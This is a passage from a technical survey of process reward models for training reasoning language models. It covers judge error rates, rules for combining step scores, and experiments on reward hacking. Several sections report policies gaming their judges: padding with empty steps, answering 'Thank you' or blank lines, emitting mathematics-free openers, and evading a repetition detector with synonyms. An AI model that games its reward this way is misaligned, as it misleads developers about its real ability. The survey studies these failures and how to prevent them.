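Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is worth doing because accepted errors do more harm. Suppose a share p of sampled solutions is correct, and a judge passes every correct solution and a share α of the wrong ones. If software picks a passing solution from a large sample, it will be correct with probability

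p / (p + (1 − p)α).

Suppose a fraction p = 0.3 of sampled solutions are correct, and the judge passes all of them along with a fraction α = 0.2 of the wrong ones. Then 0.3/0.44, or 68%, of the solutions it passes are correct, and drawing more samples can't raise that share. If the judge instead rejects some correct solutions but never passes a wrong one, a large enough sample will still include a correct solution that it passes.

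The argument is sound for picking one answer from an unlimited supply. It is weaker when generating samples takes a lot of compute, and it does not account for which correct solutions the judge rejects. For instance, if the judge always rejects proofs that omit routine algebra, drawing more samples will not get those proofs accepted.

### How small error rates grow with length

A judge that is rarely wrong about a single step can still reject most long, correct solutions. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, its mistakes are independent, and a solution passes only if every step does. A correct solution of n steps then passes with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is about 36% for 50 steps.

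| Good steps wrongly rejected | Sound 10-step proofs that pass | 50 steps | 469 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 63% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 0.008% |
| 4.3% | 64% | 11% | practically none |
| 12.7% | 26% | 0.1% | practically none |

The last two rates are those of Zhang and colleagues' judge and PRISM on PRMBench. The longest length, 469 steps, is the average Belkhiter and colleagues found in a reasoning model's solutions to hard competition problems. A judge that passes 90% of correct 50-step proofs can wrongly reject only about 0.2% of correct steps.

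*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also scores a solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities of being correct. It notes that if every step has the same chance of being wrong, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, its first wrongful rejection comes at step 50 on average.

A false step is no easier to catch in a long proof. If a judge accepts 47% of false steps and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones, a 50-step proof with one false step passes with probability 0.47 × 0.98⁴⁹, or 17%. A sound proof of the same length passes with probability 36%, so the judge favours sound proofs but still rejects most of them.

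A judge's mistakes are not independent in practice. A judge that follows an argument well will probably accept most of its steps, and one that misunderstands the notation may reject many, so more long proofs should pass than the table suggests. Some ways of combining step scores also tolerate a single rejection. But when one rejection fails a solution, a per-step accuracy of 98% is a poor guide to how accurately a judge will assess a long chain of thought.

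### University-level proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) applies the test to proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of its training. It includes 888 proofs written by language models, for problems ranging from undergraduate coursework to doctoral qualifying exams. Mathematicians with doctoral-level training judged each proof.

They kept checking after the first error, unlike ProcessBench, because the first error in a proof often doesn't matter. They separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation that a small correction would fix. A proof can therefore contain a wrong step and still count as valid. Under the first-error rule, a recoverable error would have decided the label and might have hidden a fatal one later in the proof.

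The table shows how several models did as judges. In the last column, a model gets credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if its explanation matches the experts' analysis well enough, as graded by another model.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
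| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Kong and colleagues selected plausible proofs on which an automatic verifier had given inconsistent verdicts, so these judges would probably do better on ordinary proofs. Newer models may do better on the selected proofs. The difference between the last two columns matters especially for step rewards, because a judge that rejects an invalid proof for the wrong reason gives the right reward to the whole proof but may penalize the wrong step.

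GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error, which is again the problem of acceptable gaps. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 74 contained reasoning errors such as unjustified leaps or false claims, and 25 had structural faults such as a missing part of the argument. A judge that checks one step at a time could easily overlook a missing part, because no individual step is wrong.

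On 31 doctoral-level problems, the models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between proof writing and the combined judging score was only 0.21, partly because some strong models rejected too many valid proofs. Better mathematical ability may therefore help a judge accept fewer invalid proofs without stopping it from rejecting valid ones.

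### Asking for eight acceptances

Kong and colleagues also built their own verifier from a 35-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GRPO on about 2,000 expert annotations, rewarding the quality of its explanations as well as its verdicts. Because most of the annotated proofs were invalid, the verifier became too strict and accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. The team then used the experts' corrections to repair about 1,200 faulty proofs and added them as valid examples, which raised that share to 81.4%.

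Finally, they ran the verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if it passed all eight times. If the runs were independent, this would be far too strict, because a valid proof that passes one run with probability 0.814 would pass all eight only 19% of the time (0.814⁸). An invalid proof that passes one run with probability 0.23 would almost never pass all eight.

| | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
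|---|---|---|
| One run | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight runs, if independent | 19% | over 99.99% |
| Eight runs, observed | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The observed figures are much closer to those for a single run, because the runs mostly make the same mistakes. About 15% of invalid proofs passed all eight runs, roughly two-thirds of the 23% that pass a single run. These figures are consistent with a verifier that accepts 15% of invalid proofs every time and each of the rest about once in eleven runs. Eight runs would then catch nearly all of the occasional errors and none of the persistent ones, so a ninth would change little. Xiong and colleagues saw a similarly small gain with StepWiser, where a majority vote over eight verdicts added only about two points on ProcessBench.

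Shared mistakes also make the rule usable. If the runs had erred independently, it would have rejected four in five valid proofs. The resulting Rough F1 was 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5 on the same proofs. Rough F1 is the harmonic mean of the two observed percentages and ignores whether the explanations were right. With only 94 proofs, the two-point change among valid proofs may be due to a single proof.

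Catching the persistent errors requires a source of verdicts that fails on different proofs from the verifier. One attempt mixed rollouts with a judge model, and some developers use human annotators more sparingly. Zheng and colleagues describe ActPRM, which uses human labels only when the automatic signals are uncertain. This saves labour, but an error that the verifier misses in every run produces no uncertainty, so an annotator would never see it.

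## Combining step scores into a reward

Training needs a rule for combining step scores into a reward, and a poor rule can reward the wrong behaviour even if every score is accurate. The simplest rule adds the scores. If each good step earns 0.9, a correct solution of five steps earns 4.5. The same solution earns 18 if the model pads it to twenty steps by restating premises and repeating checks, which are true but don't help. A bonus of 1 for the right answer would do little to fix this, because nineteen good steps followed by a wrong answer would still earn 17.1, compared with 5.5 for the short correct solution.

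### Padding in practice

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw models learn to do this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using PPO, once with a reward for correct answers only and once with a PRM's step scores added. Accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 24.9% to 30.6% with the answer reward alone, but with the step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

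When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although they computed nothing. Later steps were just single words and emoji. The PRM scored these at only 0.1 to 0.2, but because the scores were summed, each one still increased the reward. The response received 146 in total, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

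Simple corrections for length did not solve the problem. A fixed penalty per step and division by the number of steps both still rewarded some kinds of repetition in solutions that the researchers had padded themselves. With scores normalised as in *DeepSeekMath*, accuracy fell from 29.7% early in training to 12.4% by the fifth pass.

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. Clipping replaces a score r by min(r − η, 0), where η is a chosen threshold. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.9 or more earns nothing and an emoji that scores 0.15 costs 0.75, so padding can't raise the total. The other remedy, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the answer reward. Over the whole solution, these step rewards add up to

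(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + rₖ₋₁ = r₁,

which is 0.9 for both the five-step solution and the padded one. Counted from any later step except the last, they add up to that step's own score.

Using both remedies raised accuracy to 31.4%, slightly above the 30.6% from answer rewards alone. Across six models, the change in accuracy relative to answer rewards alone ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points when the model always chose its most likely token, and from +0.4 to +1.8 points when it sampled. The remedies therefore prevented the damage, but the step scores added little to accuracy.

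### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

An older theorem describes a kind of step bonus that can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Let Φ be a potential, meaning any function that assigns a number to each state. In reasoning, the state is the question plus the solution so far. For every move from a state s to the next state s′, training adds the bonus

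γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards and is often 1 in reasoning tasks. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, state the guarantee as follows: any policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it.

The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Over n steps, the bonuses add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀,

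because every potential in between cancels. In a task that ends, the potential of a finished response also has to be the same for all responses, and the usual choice is zero. Suppose the potential is 0.5 before the first step and 0.9 after every later step until the response ends. The two solutions then receive these bonuses:

- five steps: +0.4, three zeros, −0.9, for a total of −0.5;
- twenty steps: +0.4, eighteen zeros, −0.9, for a total of −0.5.

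Every response to the question gets −0.5, whether it is good or bad, so only the original reward can distinguish between them. Padding a response neither raises nor lowers its reward.

The bonus still helps with credit assignment. The total reward from any step onward equals the outcome reward minus the potential just before that step. If the potential estimates the chance of success, the steps that take a solution from a 20% chance to a right answer earn 0.8 in total, while steps that take it there from a 90% chance earn only 0.1.

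The guarantee holds even if the potential is a bad estimate, but it covers only which policy is optimal, not how training reaches it. A wrong potential can slow learning or lead a short run to poor solutions. Shaping also preserves every flaw in the original reward. If the verifier accepts the word "Solution" as an answer, writing "Solution" is still optimal after shaping. The theorem doesn't cover Delta, because Delta's rewards add up to the first step's score instead of a constant, so a policy can gain by opening with a step that the judge scores highly.

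Zhang and colleagues use the potential in a way that gives up this protection. Their judge estimates h, the probability that a step contains the first error, and the step's reward is log(1 − h). These rewards add up to the logarithm of the judge's estimated probability that the whole solution is correct, so the potential of a finished response is not constant. In runs with no answer check, the judge's estimate is the only reward, and the best policy is the one the judge rates highest.

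Their method nevertheless averaged 48.5% over six mathematics benchmarks without answer checks, compared with 43.7% for training on answers. Since log(1 − h) is never positive, an extra step can't raise the reward. If the judge gives each step a 90% chance of being correct, five steps lower the reward by 0.53 and twenty lower it by 2.11.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues, in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), propose rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. They estimate this chance by having a separate model, the prover, complete the solution from just before and just after the step. Restating a premise barely changes the chance, so it receives almost no reward. If the estimates are exact, the changes over a whole solution add up to the outcome (1 or 0) minus the starting chance, so padding a solution with steps that don't affect the outcome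 doesn't increase its total reward.

The choice of prover affects a step's score. Suppose the problem is to factor 8,051, and a step rewrites it as 90² − 7². A modest prover that rarely finds this step but can factor a difference of squares might go from a 5% chance of success to 90%, so the step scores 0.85. With a strong prover that succeeds 98% of the time with or without the step, the step would score zero, as it would with a prover too weak to use it. A prover is useful when its success depends on the step. This makes it less surprising that a weak prover can substantially improve a stronger policy, as Setlur and colleagues found.

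In their experiments, search guided by a model trained to predict progress was more than 8% more accurate than search guided by a reward model trained on outcomes, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. But like a rollout label, a progress score measures success in reaching the correct answer rather than whether the step is logically valid.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies summing step scores as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions usually rank them by their lowest step score, but reinforcement learning normally adds the scores. The paper's method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its value, and later steps get zero.

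Suppose five steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, where the negative score marks an error. Before training subtracts a baseline, the two rules give each step the following value:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 (error) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores from here on | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| PURE | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Summing gives the error a positive value because good steps follow it. PURE gives no credit for those later steps and also penalizes the first two steps for leading to the error. The software uses a smooth approximation that gives lower scores more weight.

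Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the step scores to get the reward, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Adding answer rewards didn't prevent the collapse. Steps that planned an approach had scored higher than steps that carried it out, so the model learned to plan without calculating anything.

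With the minimum step score and no answer checks, the model reached 49.3% accuracy, compared with 48.3% from answer rewards alone. It also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

Taking the minimum also has a weakness, because adding a step can lower a solution's value but never raise it. The safest response is therefore a very short one. For example, if the judge gives 0.95 to a response that consists only of "Thank you", adding steps to it can't raise its value above 0.95.

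| Rule | Five good steps | Padded to twenty | "Thank you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 18 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Only the sum rewards padding, but it is also the only rule that prefers the five-step solution to "Thank you".

This happened at update 270 of training, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy was writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores a step using only the question and the earlier steps, so the score doesn't depend on whether anything follows. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually ended in reward hacking, and Cheng and colleagues agree with DeepSeek-AI that this is inevitable in that case.

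They also saw a policy write whole solutions without a blank line, so the software counted each solution as a single step. This happened because training subtracted a baseline once per step, which penalised solutions with more steps.

To prevent the hacking, the team checked the final answers on a random tenth of the problems, about 800, and kept the PRM's scores on every problem. Training stayed stable, and average accuracy across the five benchmarks rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of that rise came from one competition set of 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for either reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0% and each single reward about 45.3%. With two other base models, the combination beat full answer checking by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

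Even with the answer checks, training collapsed within five updates when the team doubled the weight of the step scores. The policy began writing long, repetitive responses that still ended in a right answer. Withholding the reward from repetitive responses didn't help much, because the policy switched to near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

### How outcome rewards misplace credit

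The case for taking these risks is that outcome rewards assign credit to steps crudely. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having a language model judge every step in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's solutions to 1,000 problems. In solutions with right answers, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. An outcome reward would reinforce those wrong steps. In solutions with wrong answers, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were correct, and an outcome reward would penalise them.

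The second percentage probably overstates the problem. The judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so concluding x = 7 from the false line 5x = 6x − 7 would count as a correct step. Some misplaced rewards also do little lasting harm, because the updates largely cancel for steps that are equally common in accepted and rejected solutions.

The researchers then trained models with rewards for individual steps. For each problem, GPT-5 compared right and wrong solutions and wrote a rubric, a checklist of about seven useful steps and common mistakes. During training, a smaller language model identified which items appeared in each response and in which numbered step. The software compared each step's total score with the totals for the same-numbered step in the other responses, and added the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

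The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The two rubric methods used the same rubrics and the same judge.

| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only (DAPO, a refinement of GRPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Answer and rubric, one score per response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Answer and rubric, a score for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Assigning the rubric scores to steps thus added 3.6 and 2.8 points. This is good evidence for finer credit assignment, because both methods used the same information about each response. The reasoning seems to have improved too. The smaller model trained with step scores solved 14 of 30 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination with every step correct, compared with 10 of 29 for the version trained with one rubric score per response. Loops of self-correction appeared in 26.5% of the step-score version's responses,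 compared with 48.1% of the other version's.

Comparing responses with each other was essential because it gives no credit for rubric items that every response satisfies. Without the comparison, these items earned credit, and the model moved its entire solution into "Step 1" to collect all the credit there. Average accuracy fell to 56.8%. Xie and colleagues conclude that no response can increase its advantage by gaming the rubric. That conclusion is too strong, because a response would still gain by tricking the judge into accepting an item that the others fail.

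### Step scores as a fallback

*VeriGate* uses step scores only when the verifier's verdicts provide no training signal. If the verifier accepts some responses to a question and rejects others, *VeriGate* uses ordinary GRPO. If the verifier rejects them all, GRPO alone would produce no useful update, so *VeriGate* uses a PRM's scores. Such questions are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt at 45.6% of the MATH problems.

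In those groups, each step's value is the sum of the scores from that step to the end, minus the average of these sums over all steps in the group. Padding can therefore be rewarded again. Suppose two failed responses have five and twenty steps, and every step scores 0.9. The sums run from 4.5 down to 0.9 in the short response and from 18 down to 0.9 in the long one, and their average is 8.1. Every step of the short response is below average, so training makes all of them less likely, while the first eleven steps of the padded response become more likely. The paper proves that shifting or rescaling all the sums in a group leaves the update unchanged, but this proof doesn't cover padding a single response.

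The fallback rule limits the damage, because the verifier takes over as soon as one response succeeds. This seems to matter more than how the step scores are combined:

| Training of the 1.5B model | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant without step scores | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, on every question | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all responses fail | 26.7% |
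| VeriGate's sums, on every question | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the product rule to failed groups raised its average by almost 17 points. With this restriction, VeriGate's more elaborate credit assignment added about one point. The paper's headline improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively, and most of the smaller model's gain came from a single benchmark.

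### Process, outcome and mixed rewards

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared process and outcome rewards without a learned judge in training. A program checked a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's intermediate results on grade-school problems against those in a reference solution. The process reward was the fraction of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Mixed rewards were weighted averages of this fraction and the outcome reward. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems and the validity of the reasoning on 45 of them.

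| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 40% |

The process reward alone produced the most correct answers and the least valid reasoning. Its solutions also differed most from the reference in length, by 6.5 steps on average, against 3.6 for outcome rewards, despite the penalty. The abstract contradicts these measurements by describing the solutions as more valid and closer to the reference length. Giving the answer a small weight lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and was associated with much better reasoning, but validity was measured on few problems and each reward had only one training run. The low result for the mixture with a 0.1 weight on steps could be chance.

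Each of these rewards was a single number for the whole response, so the experiment didn't test credit assignment to individual steps. The process reward's advantage may come from partial credit, because the fraction of matching steps can differ between responses even when every answer in a group is wrong.

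## Training against a learned judge of reasoning

DeepSeek-AI's third objection was that a model-based judge "inevitably" leads to reward hacking. Models that padded their solutions were exploiting the rule for adding up scores, and a better rule stopped the padding. But a policy may also learn to produce responses that the judge itself overrates, and no rule for combining scores fixes that.

A benchmark measures how often a judge errs on a fixed set of responses, but training can push the policy toward responses that exploit those errors. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million scored responses during training, so an exploit that occurs once in a million responses would have appeared about five times. GRPO reinforces rare high scores most strongly, so training could make the exploit common even if it had barely affected the judge's average error rate.

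The policy also moves away from the responses the judge was trained on. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a judge trained on 10,000 attempts at a task. As the policy trained against this judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the policy's real success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests this happened because the policy had drifted too far from the judge's training data and the judge had seen too few attempts.

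### Edits that judges ignore and errors they miss

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, first edited fixed solutions from ProcessBench and measured how much each edit changed the scores from two judges. One judge was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues released. It looks for the first wrong step, so a solution's score is that of its worst step. The other, a Skywork model of the same size, estimates the chance of success, so a solution's score is the estimate after its last step.

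| Edit | Average change, Qwen judge | Average change, Skywork judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Logic unchanged* | | |
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder a step's sentences | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| *Logic broken* | | |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
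| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both judges correctly ignored changes in wording but were much less reliable at judging logic. One example pairs a question about the length of a rope with a solution about how far Jeff walks to work, and a judge should reject every such pairing. The paper is inconsistent about which judge did better here. Its text says Skywork did, but Qwen has the better averages.

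The Qwen judge reacted sharply to changed numbers and usually to unfounded assumptions, so Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that these judges detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning is too strong for it. Some of the inserted assumptions may also be harmless. For example, one is that two numbers are greater than 20, which spoils the solution only if a later step relies on it. Still, the Qwen judge's scores hardly changed when there was no question, so they must depend largely on how the solution reads by itself.

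### Two ways to satisfy a judge

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, using only a judge's scores as the reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%, about one problem in 30. With the Qwen judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's abstract summarizes the two runs together as reaching rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

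The two exploits were nearly opposite, and each suited what the judge measures. The policy trained against the Skywork judge wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, which looks like progress and so raises that judge's estimate of success. The policy trained against the Qwen judge answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no wrong step. Cheng and colleagues' policy exploited the same weakness when it wrote "Thank you".

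Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork judge was rewarding by having the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 examination rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which the researchers attribute to style. The other 57% could reflect better reasoning, but it could also come from any other feature that survives rephrasing, such as the number of steps, and accuracy on the training problems had barely changed.

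Rephrasing ordinary solutions had changed the Skywork judge's scores by only 0.02. That test used the larger Skywork model, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a judge's scores can seem unaffected by style until a policy learns a style that raises them.

Resisting one kind of attack also didn't guarantee that a judge would resist another. In a separate test, the researchers used the judges' internal gradients to search for short strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search fooled the small Skywork judge, even on new problems, but had little or no success with the two larger judges. The Qwen judge resisted this search but was the one that ordinary training defeated within 100 steps.

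These runs show how quickly hacking can happen, but they were an unusually hard test. There were only about 30 training problems, and the policy could solve almost none of them at first. It therefore had few correct solutions to learn from, and an empty or showy response was the easiest way to raise the reward. Both judges also predate the reasoning models that are now best at finding errors, and neither writes out an analysis before giving a score.

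### A judge that two policies did not hack

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, tested the "inevitably" claim more directly. They trained two judges from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same PRM800K solutions, one with the human labels and one without. For the judge without labels, they inserted plus and minus signs after the steps to mark a possible first error, and measured the probability that a language model assigned to those signs. They did this for about 13 solutions at a time, so that the model could use earlier ones as examples. They then trained the judge to pick the error positions that made the signs most probable.

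Three policies trained against each judge for up to 532 updates, using Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule and no answer checks.

| Policy | Judge trained on human labels | Judge trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | hacking after several hundred updates | no sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | hacking within 50 updates | no sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hacking at about update 30 | hacking at about update 100 |

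The two policies that didn't hack their judge also became better at mathematics. The smaller one averaged 47.3% across three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% after training on checked answers, and the larger one averaged 54.3%, compared with 52.6%. Yet the unsupervised judge isn't especially good at finding errors. It scored between 40 and 58 on the four ProcessBench problem sets. These results support Agrawal and colleagues' argument that developers should evaluate a step judge by the policy it produces.

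The policies also hacked the two judges differently. Those that hacked the supervised judge wrote blank lines, which it scored at about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B hacked the unsupervised judge by writing one correct opening step and stopping. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3 for n, for example, it split the equation into its two cases and solved neither. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third judge by the ordinary supervised method, using labels from the unsupervised judge. With this judge, blank responses disappeared and the policy put its whole solution into a single step. The labels therefore seem to determine the type of exploit more than the training method does, though the researchers don't know why the unsupervised judge's labels are more robust.

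Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems did not consistently improve accuracy or delay hacking here, although it had stabilized Cheng and colleagues' training. Under the supervised judge, the smallest policy began hacking sooner with these checks than without them.

These experiments refute the claim that hacking "inevitably" occurs, if that means every useful run against a learned judge ends in hacking. They don't rule out that hacking would occur eventually. Each run scored about 270,000 responses, a twentieth of the number in R1-Zero's training, and a longer run might have found an exploit.

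### Flaws planted in a judge

Outside mathematics there is often no answer to check, so researchers can't easily tell when hacking begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge, which it acknowledges is not ground truth either. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by planting a known flaw. One judge scored each response against a rubric, a second looked for an irrelevant feature, and the reward was

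reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The feature was a set of favoured words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The researchers used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on following instructions and on answering health questions, with one feature per run. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings in instruction tasks or for the fixed format in health answers. The researchers think these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find them in time. So even when a flaw certainly exists and exploiting it would earn a high reward, a given run doesn't always lead to hacking.

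When hacking began varied widely. To explain why, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This ratio is the odds that the feature appears in a successful response divided by the odds that it appears in an unsuccessful one.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | favoured words | 0.91 | 91 |
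| Health | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier when the feature was more common in good responses, probably because training for quality also reinforces whatever accompanies it. This is similar to the correctness-to-hack leakage in Moya and colleagues' analysis. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

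The exploit then spread faster if the policy could produce it easily. When simply asked to, the model produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. Only the format spread slowly after onset, and changing the size of the bonus didn't speed it up.

A model that learned to hack its reward could still end up better than it started. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. The run that learned to praise itself ended at 36.1, but the run that learned to use favoured words ended at 44.4, keeping part of the improvement.

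Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs without access to the separate scores. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, and measures when that shortcut spread. The best version detected when hacking began in all six runs, with an average error of 20 training steps, while monitors that examined each response separately missed three of the onsets. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test didn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Using such a detector to penalize a model during training is risky, because rewarding or penalizing visible reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions.

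A more accurate judge wouldn't fix every fault, because the rubric can omit something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model had gained mostly on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as completeness.

### Updating the judge during training

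If a policy becomes too capable for its judge to assess reliably, a developer can retrain the judge, but partial repairs may not last. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a model that had learned three families of exploits. When the researchers blocked two, the hacking concentrated on the third. In another run, 80 steps of training on the true reward nearly eliminated hacking. When the flawed reward returned, hacking became established again in only 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

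Continual updates would avoid leaving a known flaw in place, but labelling new steps throughout training is expensive. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, found a way to do without step labels. Their judge is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy. It gives each token the score

β log(judge's probability of the token / reference model's probability of it),

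where the reference is a fixed copy of the starting policy and β is 0.05. A token to which the judge gives probability 0.6 and the reference 0.3 scores 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The method, called PRIME, repeats this loop:

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 questions.
2. A program checks the answers, or runs the tests if the task is programming. The software drops questions that are too easy or too hard.
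3. The judge scores every token of the remaining responses.
4. The software updates the judge so that a response's total score better predicts whether it passed the check.
5. The software updates the policy using both the token scores and the results of the check.

The judge scores individual tokens, so nobody has to decide where a reasoning step begins. It learns only from checks that the policy's training already requires, which answers part of DeepSeek-AI's complaint about the resources needed to retrain a judge. After 240 updates, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on outcomes alone. It reached the same training reward as the outcome-only model in 40% as many training steps.

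Cui and colleagues also compared updated judges with a fixed one that was first trained on 500,000 additional solutions. The fixed judge was highly accurate at first in telling right responses from wrong ones, but its accuracy gradually fell as the policy changed, while the updated judges became more accurate.

PRIME trains its judge on whether final answers are correct. Frequent updates keep the judge current as the policy changes, but they still train it to give a high score to a Miracle Step, an unsupported jump to the right answer.

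A prover-verifier game adds deliberate mistakes to the judge's training data. Kirchner and colleagues used this design on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, is then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays a "helpful" role and incorrect ones when it plays a "sneaky" role. The verifier retrains on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time limits became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. Solutions count as correct if they reach the known final answer, so this game, too, has no independent test of whether a step is valid.

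### Checking the verifier's own criticisms

Cheng and colleagues had called for judges that write out their analysis and for training the judge and the policy in turn. DeepSeek did both within a year of publishing its objections. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) described a model for writing proofs, a task DeepSeek had left out of R1's training.

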